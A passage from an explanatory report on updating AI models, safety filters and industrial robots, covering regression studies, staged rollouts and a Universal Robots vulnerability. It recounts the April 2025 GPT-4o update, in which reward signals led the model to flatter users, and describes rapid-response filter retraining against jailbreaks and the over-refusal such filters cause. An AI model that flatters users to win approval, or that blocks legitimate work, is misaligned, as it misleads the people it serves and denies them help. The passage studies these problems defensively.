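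*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that these findings do not prove the intruders could not have changed anything. Hugging Face's fuller report of July 27 says the intruders obtained write permissions, although the company found no unauthorised changes in the software it had released. To judge whether the models were changed, outsiders depend on Hugging Face's investigation, which outside forensic specialists supported.

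Publishers' signatures would have let users check the models themselves. An intruder with write access could replace a model but couldn't sign it as the original publisher without also taking over the publisher's key or account. But the intruder could delete the signature file, and software that accepts unsigned models would still load the replacement.

Kaggle's prototype would need another safeguard because the hub itself confirms the uploader's identity. An attacker who took over the hub's identity service could probably obtain valid certificates in any publisher's name. Each false signature would appear in the public log, so publishers who monitored the log could find it.

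## Changing a model or filter that is already in use

The maker of the warehouse robot still has to repair the model that ignores the stop command after a certain phrase. An engineer could fix a fault in the gripper firmware by rewriting the faulty lines, but a model's weights have no such lines. The maker can train the model further on examples of the phrase, but training adjusts a huge number of weights at once. The model uses the same weights for every other instruction, so the repair may change how it responds to those too.

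### How retraining differs from a patch

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose the robot rates each parcel for shininess and size, from 0 to 1, and uses a soft grip if the score is above 1:

score = 1.0 × shininess + 0.5 × size

A wrapped vase with a shininess of 0.6 and a size of 0.6 scores 0.9, so the robot grips it firmly and breaks it. A heavy steel box, with 0.8 and 0.2, also scores 0.9, and for the box a firm grip is right. The maker retrains the model on the vase, which raises the first weight to 1.3:

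vase: 1.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.08, so the robot now grips it softly

steel box: 1.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.14, so the robot grips this softly too, and drops it

A programmer could have added a rule that wrapped vases get the soft grip, which would not have changed the grip on the steel box. But the rule would do nothing for a glass lamp that nobody thought to list, while the retrained model might handle the lamp correctly. Developers retrain models so that a correction spreads to similar cases, but they can't fully control which cases the model treats as similar.

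Ordinary software changes also have distant effects, so this contrast is easy to exaggerate. CrowdStrike's faulty rules, a small data file, crashed millions of computers. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes the software that runs language models at Alibaba, notes that a change to a shared component can affect models other than the one that prompted it. Alibaba's engineers therefore retest the existing configurations that depend on the component.

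They can do so because they can work out which configurations those are. Nobody has a dependable way to make the equivalent list for a change of weights. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that a new model version would fail a question the old version got right. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions. On harder mathematics and programming tasks, measures of how far the two versions disagreed helped more often. None of the signs worked across all tasks and updates, so a maker has to test broadly after retraining and will still miss some problems.

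### Prompts, filters, adapters and new weights

The maker can change the robot's behavior in several ways, and only some of them modify the weights. The times below are rough estimates for a hosted model, except for the two from OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o.

| Change | Speed | Reach | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours; OpenAI did it in a night | Every request that carries the prompt | The model may follow the new order unevenly or apply it too widely |
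| Filter | Hours to days, once there are examples to train on | Only what passes through the filter | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Adapter | Days | Every request for which it is switched on | Shifts in other answers, which end when the maker switches it off |
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) | Days to weeks, with testing | Every request | Shifts in any answer |
| Full replacement | Weeks or months for a new model; about 24 hours for OpenAI's return to an old one | Every request | Shifts in any answer, and prompts or filters that no longer suit the model |

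Makers can limit the damage with a fast, crude change while they prepare a slower one. For the stop command, the maker could start with a filter that recognises the word "stop" and halts the motors before the model receives the instruction. This is ordinary code, so an engineer can read and test it. It is probably also the better permanent solution, because a safety function shouldn't depend on how a language model interprets a sentence.

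An adapter is fitted to the weights of a particular base model. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSCLE* that when a developer updates the base model, everyone who has trained adapters for it has to train them again.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Suppose the maker tests both versions of the model on 1,000 instructions. The old one gets 900 right and the new one 920, which looks like a clear improvement. Comparing the answers one by one gives a fuller picture:

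| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The gain of 20 is the difference between 50 repairs and 30 *regressions* (also called negative flips), which are cases that worked before the update and fail after it. The number of regressions can't be calculated from the two totals alone. Totals of 900 and 920 right answers could have come from an update with no regressions, if the new model kept every right answer and added 20, or from one with as many as 80, if all of the new model's mistakes were on questions the old model got right.

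A warehouse whose routine depends on some of those 30 instructions is worse off after the update. Rolling back to the old model would make all 30 work again but bring back the 50 errors that the update fixed.

Echterhoff and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter for two small open models, Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2, then compared the adapted models on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but the answers to 10.27% of all questions went from right to wrong. A slightly larger share must have gone from wrong to right.

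To reduce the losses, the team trained a *compatibility adapter* for the new model. Where the adapter predicted the next piece of text correctly, training pulled it towards the new model's output, and where it was wrong, towards the old model's. This cut the regressions on HellaSwag by about 40%, to 6.1% of questions, and raised accuracy to 79.53%. The adapter reduced regressions much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such update they increased slightly. The method also needs the detailed output probabilities of both versions, which customers of a hosted model generally don't get.

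Sheng and Lu compared five more recent updates of open models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted regressions as a share of the answers the old model got right, so 30 regressions in the example above would be 3.3% rather than 3%. On a school mathematics test, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 lost 31 of 1,196 right answers, or 2.6%. On a harder mathematics test, the update from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 lost 248 of 449, or 55.2%, even though the overall score rose by 1.8 percentage points.

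The larger figures need some caution. The older models did poorly on several of these tests, and some of their "lost" right answers may have been lucky guesses. Each model also answered each question only once, in a mode that always picks the most probable next word. A hosted model's answers usually vary between runs, so a single change from right to wrong could be chance.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) accounted for chance by asking each model every question 50 times. They put 900 questions to three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and collected 135,000 answers. They counted a question as reliably worse after an update only if the difference was statistically significant and the success rate had fallen by at least 20 percentage points. A fall from 45 right answers out of 50 to 30 would qualify. As a check, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times,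 applied the same rules, and found essentially no reliable changes.

| Update | Test | Change in score (percentage points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
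| 5.5 to Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The drop in the last row is almost entirely due to superficial differences in format. It shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when Xu and Wu used a looser scoring rule that ignored them. Sol followed the instructions about as well as GPT-5.5 but formatted its answers less exactly. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a robot's control program that expects a command in a fixed format might reject the answer or misread it.

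Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions across all the comparisons, including the direct step from GPT-5.4 to Sol. A customer who tried each question once on each version would miss most of them, because one randomly chosen answer from each version showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202.

The percentages don't carry over directly to everyday use. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models scored neither very high nor very low, because changes show up on such tests. They also covered only one company's models. The share of regressions should be smaller for routine requests that both versions nearly always handle correctly.

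Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used language models to grade how relevant a text was to a search query, keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the model version. With one prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.80% to 35.63% on one set of queries. With a different prompt, the same replacement raised agreement from 38.95% to 45.06%. A maker whose filter is a general language model with a carefully written prompt should expect similarly unpredictable changes when the underlying model is replaced.

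Sheng and Lu kept the old model running alongside the new one and sent it the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk of regression. In the three cases they tested, this repaired roughly 27 to 31% of the regressions, but it also lost correct answers that only the new model produced. Accuracy clearly rose in only one case, by 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems. They also chose the warning sign for each case after seeing the results, so a maker who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

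### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These studies score answers as right or wrong, and the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would have passed most tests of that kind. OpenAI published two accounts of the problem. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback from users. The second, from May 2, 2025, describes several changes that each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

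In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several *reward signals* rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.9 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, honesty wins:

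honest: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If each signal counts for half, the order reverses:

honest: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

flattering: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

OpenAI hasn't published the real weightings, and outsiders can't check its explanation.

Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, programming and conversation. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

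None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related issues, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The A/B test could not fill this gap because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped train the model. If flattery earns approval, a flattering model will score well in both training and the A/B test.

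The expert testers' doubts were vague, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and positive reactions from users, and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI made a quick fix to the system prompt on Sunday and began restoring the earlier model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old model back first and paying users later on Tuesday. Most users therefore had the flattering model for three to five days, though it was milder after the prompt change. ChatGPT had about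 500 million weekly users at the time.

The recovery was fast for this field, partly because OpenAI still had a working earlier version, as a device with A/B slots does. OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to reverse it.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. The company also said it would test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. OpenAI made these promises within days of the failure, and the two accounts can't show how well it has kept them.

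No developer appears to have published a comparably detailed account of withdrawing a model in 2026. A smaller lapse, which concerned usage quotas rather than the quality of answers, also came from relying on summary figures that hid a group of users. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that, before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, his team had looked at average and median usage and missed the cases where usage was much higher.

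Alibaba's procedure is more cautious. A new version of its serving software must first pass regression tests, then runs on a limited part of the live service. Engineers compare its error rates, abnormal outputs, delays and resource use with those of the current version. If they find a regression, they stop the rollout and can return to the previous version. These checks would catch crashes and garbled text, but they would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery because the flattering responses were fluent, fast and popular with users.

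### Retraining a filter after an attack

A developer can respond to a new jailbreak without touching the model by retraining the filter in front of it. This is the "rapid response" that Anthropic lists among its safeguards. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, set out a method and measured how well it worked:

1. The developer finds a successful attack by reviewing conversations after they have taken place.
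2. A language model writes many variants that use the same trick to ask for different harmful things. The team made 1,000 for each type of attack.
3. The developer retrains the filter on the variants, mixed with harmless requests.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold to keep the overall share of refusals about where it was.

The second step matters because a filter trained on one example may learn only its exact wording. Generating more variants improved the results greatly, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

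The team tried five defences against six known types of attack on three language models. Retraining the filter, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, worked best. After the filter had learned from one example of each type, new attacks of the same types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions it had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. If 60 of 100 attempts had originally worked, about one in 400 of the familiar attacks and four in 100 of the modified ones would still succeed.

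A filter made of text patterns, also written by a language model, adapted quickly too but was less effective against modified attacks. Retraining the classifier only minimally increased refusals of harmless requests. But the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize that collection.

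The figures also start from the moment the developer has an example of the attack. If it takes three weeks to notice an attack and one day to retrain the filter, the window of exposure is 22 days, and faster training can shorten it by at most a day. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, which is harder when an attacker splits a task into innocent-looking parts.

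Running a filter can also increase refusals and computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system of filters that guarded a Claude model against questions about chemical weapons. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The extra computation was "moderate", since separate classifiers also had to read the conversations.

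*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a redesign that adds a *probe*, a very small classifier that works on the numbers the main model already computes while processing a conversation. This takes far less compute than running a second model. The best probe beat the smallest separate classifier in the comparison and nearly matched one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining probes with separate classifiers made the system harder to attack and reduced the compute it needed. For these tests, the researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, so that figure doesn't measure how often the systems refuse in live use.

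Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. If its filter stops 95 of the attacks but also refuses 0.1% of harmless requests, it refuses about 1,000 harmless requests a day, which is more than 90% of everything it refuses. A developer who tightens the filter after each new attack and never loosens it will slowly make the service worse for legitimate users.

A robot's false refusal can have physical consequences. Suppose the maker retrains the filter after someone tricks the robot into using its parcel knife dangerously. If the new filter also blocks "cut the tape", work stops, and if it blocks "cut the power", the result could be worse. Filter updates therefore need the same case-by-case comparison as new weights, with particular attention to commands the robot must never refuse.

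If a filter uses probes trained on the internal activations of one version of a model, it can't be relied on after the weights change, so the maker would have to train and test new probes for every model update. A separate classifier that reads only text can stay in place, though the new model may be vulnerable to different attacks.

### The case for a fixed version

Many customers would prefer that the developer not change the model they use. *Version pinning* lets a customer choose a version and keep it until they decide to switch. A warehouse, for example, can then test the version it will use and investigate an accident with the same model that was running at the time.

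Researchers also need versions that don't change. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which updates to a commercial service for rating offensive text changed previous results and even the ranking of the models being tested.

A pinned model also keeps its faults. If the warehouse had pinned the version that ignores the stop command, the danger would remain until the warehouse moved to a new version. A developer can ease the conflict by updating only the filter and leaving the weights unchanged, or by offering the one correction separately from other changes. Both approaches have side effects, but they leave the customer with much less to retest.

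Pinning a hosted model also works only while the developer keeps that model available. Xu and Wu note that companies retire models on published schedules, after which customers must switch to a successor or lose access. Keeping an old model available takes computing capacity and maintenance, so some limit is reasonable, but a customer with a safety-critical use needs enough notice to test the replacement.

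A version name may not cover everything that affects a model's answers, either. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of Claude models in which Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day, then wrote one that failed a check the next day under the same model name. The paper suggests that the developer changed its infrastructure without announcing it. Random variation could explain a single failure just as well, and only repeated runs could distinguish the two explanations.

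Customers can prepare for the next version by keeping a fixed set of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact set covering the main tasks and all earlier failures. The software would run these tests whenever the model, prompt templates or underlying documents change. The new output needn't match the old word for word, so the tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive information.

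For a rare but dangerous fault, the number of trials matters more than the variety of cases. Suppose the new model ignores "stop" once in every 100 attempts. The chance that it passes 300 independent trials without a mistake is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If a model obeys the stop command in all 300 trials, a failure rate of 1% is unlikely, but the test doesn't rule out a rate of one in 1,000. A model with that rate would pass the same test about 74% of the time. A busy warehouse may give the command thousands of times a year and would then see several failures at that rate, which is another reason to put the stop function in ordinary code.

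### Weights that no update reaches

People who download a model get the most complete form of version pinning, because the developer can't change or retire their copy. If GPT-4o had been a downloadable model, its users could have kept the earlier files and refused the update that made it more flattering.

A developer that releases an open-source model loses the ability to correct mistakes in copies other people hold. Marketing AI Institute, a site for marketing professionals, quotes the commentator Roetzer as saying of the GPT-4o case that with an open-source model "you can't roll these things back." The developer can't, but each owner can still go back to an earlier version if they hear about the problem and kept the files.

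Derived models make a deployed model harder to fix. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous fault in a base model that other people have fine-tuned into 40 versions, each available in five quantized sizes. Correcting the base model repairs none of those 200 files, any of which may contain the fault. The creator of each version would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base, test the result and quantize it again, and some will have lost interest or lost their training data. Fine-tuning may also have removed the fault from some versions, so somebody has to test each one.

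Adapters can't simply be reused on the corrected model either, because even a slight change to the weights makes an adapter's effect uncertain until someone tests it. Echterhoff and colleagues' method for keeping old and new versions consistent doesn't cover changes of vocabulary, so it doesn't apply if the developer also changed the tokenizer.

Filters offer little help once a model's weights have been downloaded, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Quick updates to a published filter may help careful operators, but they don't affect someone who wants to use the model for harm and never installs the filter.

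A robot maker that builds a downloaded model into its products can correct it more easily than someone with a copy on a laptop, because it can send new weights to its robots through its own update channel whenever the model's developer publishes a correction. But the developer may not know that the robots exist, so the maker has to watch for new versions itself. It also has to repeat its own fine-tuning on each new version and check that the robots still move as they should.

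## Why robots are hard to update

After the maker of a warehouse robot has tested an update, somebody still has to install it on machines that drive around, lift things and work close to people. Unlike a laptop, which can restart almost anywhere, a robot that restarts with its arm raised might drop a parcel, and it may have to find its joint positions again before it can move safely.

### From the charger back to work

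Suppose release 5.4 contains new software for the robot's main computer and new firmware for its wheel and gripper controllers. A careful installation has seven stages, and a power failure does different damage at each.

| Stage | What happens | If the power fails or the update stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The robot finishes its task, puts down the parcel, drives to its charger and rests its arm on a support | The old release keeps running |
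| Stop | The brakes engage, the motors lose power and the robot ignores new orders | The old release starts again; an arm without brakes sinks if nothing supports it |
| Install on the main computer | The update agent writes the new system and restarts | With A/B slots, the robot starts the old copy; with a single copy, it may not start at all |
| Install on the motor controllers | The main computer sends each controller its firmware | Some controllers have new firmware and others old; one that was halfway through may need a technician with a cable |
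| Recalibrate | The robot checks its joint positions, camera and force sensor | The software is complete, but the robot may misjudge distances or forces |
| Test safety functions | A technician tries the emergency stop and the speed and force limits | Nobody knows whether the limits work, so the robot has to stay locked |
| Return to work | The robot works slowly under supervision, then normally | The robot restarts and repeats its health check; it can still go back if its minimum version has not risen |

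The motor controllers need the most planning because an interrupted update can leave the robot with a mixture of versions. The maker can first give them firmware that accepts both the old and the new messages from the main computer, and then update the main computer. The parts can then still communicate if the update is interrupted at any point. If the maker can't do this, the main computer should compare all the version numbers at every start and keep the motors off until they match.

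Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of robot arms, uses a manual version of this sequence. In its *Update Procedure*, a technician copies the update to a USB stick, plugs it into the control box and starts the installation on the *teach pendant*, the handheld screen for programming the robot. The control box restarts and updates its own firmware and the pendant's. The joint firmware is updated when the technician next switches on the arm. A robot with a release older than 5.5 needs each release in turn up to 5.5 before the newest one, so a robot on 5.3 needs three installations.

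Universal Robots' *Software Updates* warns that switching off the control box during an update can cause data loss and malfunction. It also says the robot's motions may change after an update.

Atlas Copco, which makes industrial tools, has a fallback for failed updates. A controller that repeatedly fails to start enters a rescue mode, where a technician can install new firmware, according to the company's *Update Software Version*. But an update can also replace the rescue software. The fallback is probably least reliable during that step, and the company tells users not to cut the power while it runs.

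### Are the reasons for waiting good ones?

Factories often postpone updates to avoid *downtime*, when a machine produces nothing. Robotiq, which sells palletising equipment for Universal Robots' arms, estimates that the installation takes 15 to 20 minutes. For 40 robots and one technician, that comes to

40 × 20 minutes = 800 minutes, or a little over 13 hours

If each robot also needs two hours of tests, the total rises to about 93 hours. Downtime is therefore a good reason to delay an update until the next maintenance shift, but not for a year. Waiting can also move the downtime to a worse moment. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.25.x* (2026) says that UR20 and UR30 robots built before April 2026 need release 5.25.2 before they can take new versions of two joints as spare parts. An owner who has skipped updates may discover this only when an arm breaks on the production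 line.

A poor network connection makes a robot harder to update but need not prevent it. The Universal Robots manual for release 5.26 still describes updates by USB stick, so a robot with no connection can get the same file as any other, though its owner has to hear about the update and send someone to the machine. A slow connection is a nuisance for a mobile robot that downloads a large model, since ten gigabytes of weights take about four and a half hours at 5 megabits per second. With A/B slots, the robot can keep working during the download.

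A harder problem is that the owner may not control the robot's configuration. Manufacturers often sell an arm to an *integrator*, a company that adds the gripper, sensors, safety equipment and programs for a particular job. For this reason, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) classes the bare robot as partly completed machinery. An update from the arm's maker can break something the integrator added. For one release, Universal Robots told users that add-on programs with modified device drivers had to be recompiled, which the owner may be unable to do. In *Update RobotWare to a newer version*, a thread on the robot maker ABB's forum, a user reports that another company's plug-in disrupted an upgrade and that attempts to restore the backup then kept failing. This is one person's account, but an owner could reasonably want to consult the integrator before updating.

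Robotiq similarly advises customers to contact its support team and to update the robot's software "only when it is truly necessary." That makes sense for a new feature, but for a security patch the owner needs to know who decides whether it is necessary and how soon they will test it. Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) says that production staff, IT, maintenance and the integrator each see only part of the problem, and recommends covering security in maintenance contracts.

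Owners are also right to worry about regressions. According to Universal Robots' release notes, release 5.23 introduced two faults in the handling of Modbus, an old protocol for exchanging values between factory machines. A robot starting up could report zeros instead of the values other machines had written. Release 5.25.1 contained the fix.

Release 5.25.0, from December 2025, contained a deliberate change that could stop a working line. It reversed most of the signals that the robot sends over PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety messages, to the *programmable logic controller* (PLC) that coordinates the machines around it. Before the change, a 1 meant that the robot was performing a safety stop. Universal Robots' *Changes to PROFIsafe 5.25* now assigns that meaning to 0. With an old program, the PLC misreads both values:

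robot working normally: it sends 1, and the PLC reads "stopping"

robot stopping: it sends 0, and the PLC reads "working normally"

The new convention is safer because a lost signal also reads as 0, which means stop. But somebody has to update the robot and the PLC program together.

Old releases have faults too, some of them dangerous. An owner who fears regressions has good reason to test an update on one robot first, but not to leave the other 39 on the old release indefinitely.

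### When a change requires a new safety assessment

Changing a safety system can require extra paperwork and tests. Rockwell Automation's *Firmware Upgrade Guidelines for Safety Controllers* covers controllers that monitor emergency stops and similar functions. It explains that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, requires an impact analysis before anyone upgrades part of a certified system. The engineer reads the release notes for changes to safety functions, checks that the hardware and firmware are compatible, and assesses the risk of every relevant change. The update also removes the controller's safety signature, a code that identifies the approved configuration, so the engineer has to generate a new one.

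This doesn't always mean testing everything again. Rockwell lets engineers limit the new tests to those the risk assessment requires. For the PROFIsafe change, Universal Robots requires a certified safety officer to authorise the new configuration with a password, even though no safety limit changes. The officer's visit takes time, but it involves much less work than a complete recertification.

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, got a new edition in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and its new cybersecurity requirements apply only as far as they concern robot safety, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it also requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition, which gives engineers more to consider after an update. Part 2 covers the complete installation, from design to maintenance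 (ISO, 2025). The scope in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in someone's home.

IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, deals with patching more directly. Part 4-1 requires suppliers who claim compliance to test their security updates, document them and deliver them in a form customers can authenticate, though suppliers set their own time frames. Part 2-1 covers the factory's security programme, including patch management. A participant in the ISO 10218 revision, writing in ELE Times, would have liked the robot standard to put more emphasis on IEC 62443.

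These standards are not laws, though a law or contract can make one binding. CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of ISO 10218 Part 2, requires members of the European standards body to adopt it as a national standard, but that does not oblige every factory to follow it. Companies often follow standards to show that they have met a general legal duty to keep machinery safe. Carmakers face more specific rules for updates under UN Regulation No. 156.

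A required impact analysis can delay a patch but does not prohibit it. Many factories follow a stricter rule, "never change a running system", but only by custom. According to Hannover Messe's article, this custom leaves old network connections in place because nobody dares to remove them. It probably also keeps a good deal of old software in use.

### CVE-2026-8153: a patch on a USB stick

Universal Robots' arms are *cobots*, robots designed to work beside people. Their software, PolyScope 5, includes the Dashboard Server, which lets other computers load, start and stop the robot's programs. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found that the server passed text from the network to the operating system without removing characters that have a special meaning there, so an attacker could use them to add a command.

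Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. An attacker can take over the robot's controller without a password if the robot runs a release older than 5.25.1, its Dashboard Server is enabled, and the attacker can reach the server's network port. Universal Robots adds that its robots aren't designed to be accessible from the internet and that company firewalls typically block such access.

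Those conditions are less reassuring in a factory. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens says that customers connect cobots to a network to collect data, operate other equipment or control the robot remotely. These networks are often *flat*, meaning any computer on them can reach any other. An intruder who gets into one office computer might then reach a cobot, and in the worst case the whole fleet.

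Release 5.25.1 fixed the flaw on March 19, 2026. Its release notes mentioned only "Security fixes", and the advisory explaining the danger came 53 days later, on May 11. Delaying the details gives careful owners time to update before attackers know what to look for, but it also gives owners little reason to hurry, and attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new software. ITPro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them* reports that attackers may have done this with a similar flaw in Lantronix devices, which connect older machines to a network. An attack hit a decoy device after Lantronix released a patch, but two weeks before the researchers published their findings.

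Universal Robots' customers had another reason to install 5.25.1. The company's *Safety Notice* (2026), published on March 24, reported that in releases 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, network services kept running even when the screen showed them as disabled. Some services also accepted remote commands while a person was controlling the robot with the teach pendant. If the owner had manually opened the ports, someone on the network could have moved the arm while a person stood within its reach. The company considered this unlikely and had received no reports of it, but warned that it could cause serious injury or death.

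An owner who has stayed on release 5.24 to avoid the PROFIsafe change has to accept that change to get the security fix, because all later releases include the change. Universal Robots also maintains release 5.12 for customers who want long-term stability, but its advisory lists every release before 5.25.1 as affected and mentions no separate fix for 5.12.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had received no reports of public attacks using the flaw as of May 14, according to its advisory *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026) calls exploitation in the wild confirmed, but neither CISA's advisory nor the manufacturer's supports that claim, so it is best treated as unverified. CISA's statement covers only reported attacks, though, and a factory might not notice one. CISA also assessed that attackers could automate the attack, according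 to the GCVE (2026) copy of the official record.

A flaw that nobody is attacking may also be attacked later. In August 2026, Siemens disclosed a flaw in Node-RED, a programming tool in some of its industrial devices. In Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (2026), the security company VulnCheck says that one of its decoys caught an attack on October 30, more than two months later. The same address tried 16 times in three days, apparently as part of an automated search for many different flaws. Some attempts installed a backdoor that survives a restart, so an owner who patches after a break-in may still have to remove an intruder.

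### Making updates less disruptive

A maker can reduce the need for new safety assessments by separating the safety controller from the software that changes often. In the warehouse robot, a small independent chip could monitor speed and gripper force and cut the motor power if either exceeds its limit. The AI model could not change those limits. The maker could then send out new weights every week and leave the safety firmware alone for years.

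This works only if the safety assessment relies on the chip and not on the model behaving safely. A force limit won't stop the robot from gently putting a knife in the wrong place. Updates for the chip and the model also have to be released separately, even if the hardware is already separate. PolyScope 5.25.1 combined security fixes with new force control and a setting that lets users turn off a torque limit in the wrist, which gives a safety officer much more to review than the fixes alone would.

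*Live patching* avoids the restart by changing a program while it runs. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction*, developed a method called StackPatch for the kind of small chip that might control a motor:

1. The patch places a marker where the faulty code begins.
2. When the program reaches the marker, the processor triggers an *exception*, its built-in response to errors, and saves the values it was working with.
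3. A small program finds the right patch and runs it. The patch can change the saved values.
4. The processor restores the values and continues with the original code or skips the faulty part.

Suppose a gripper controller copies incoming messages without checking their length, so a message that is too long overwrites other memory. A patch could check the length first, pass messages that fit to the original code and reject the rest.

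Zhou and colleagues fixed 102 published flaws this way on three types of processor, and each detour took fewer than 260 clock cycles. On a chip that runs 100 million cycles a second, that is at most

260 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0000026 seconds, or 2.6 microseconds

A motor controller that adjusts its output 1,000 times a second has 1,000 microseconds for each round, so it would hardly notice.

The tests covered medical devices, industrial control software and network services, so the method still has to be tested in a robot's joints. Some chips also support only two to eight hardware markers. The alternatives work only for code in certain kinds of memory, or require the maker to prepare the program in advance. Because the exception code on such chips can usually change any part of memory, a live patch needs the same signature check as a full update. Live patching seems most useful for urgent security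 fixes that can't wait for a maintenance shift. It still requires an impact analysis, because the code has changed.

Engineers can do a lot of testing on a new control model before any robot moves. In a *replay test*, they feed recorded camera images and sensor readings to the old and new models and compare the movements each one outputs. If the two differ by more than two centimetres in 40 of 10,000 cases, an engineer can look at all 40. But a recording can't show the results of the new model's movements. If the new model reaches for a parcel from the left, the recorded images still show the old approach from the right.

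A *simulation* recalculates the scene after every movement, so it can show whether the new approach knocks over a box. It can also repeat dangerous situations thousands of times without risk. But it only approximates friction, soft packaging and worn rubber, which often determine whether a grip holds. A model that passes both tests is ready for a few supervised robots, but not yet for the whole fleet.

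### How many robots to test on

In a staged rollout, the size of the first group determines which faults it is likely to reveal. Suppose a fault affects one robot in 200, independently of the others. The chance that at least one robot in a group of 100 shows it is

1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

The maker would more likely than not see nothing wrong and continue the rollout. With 600 robots, the chance is

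1 − (199/200)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

As a rule of thumb, a group needs about 3N robots to have a 95% chance of showing at least one case of a failure that affects one robot in N. For a failure that affects one in 200, that is about 600 robots. This assumes that someone notices every failure. If the robots report only half the failures, the chance for 600 robots falls to about 78%.

The assumption of independence can do more damage. Imagine a fleet of 20,000 robots in 200 warehouses, 100 in each. One warehouse is a cold store, and the new release fails on every robot there because the gripper's rubber is stiffer. The fault still affects one robot in 200. But if the maker tests on all the robots in six randomly chosen warehouses, the chance of including the cold store is

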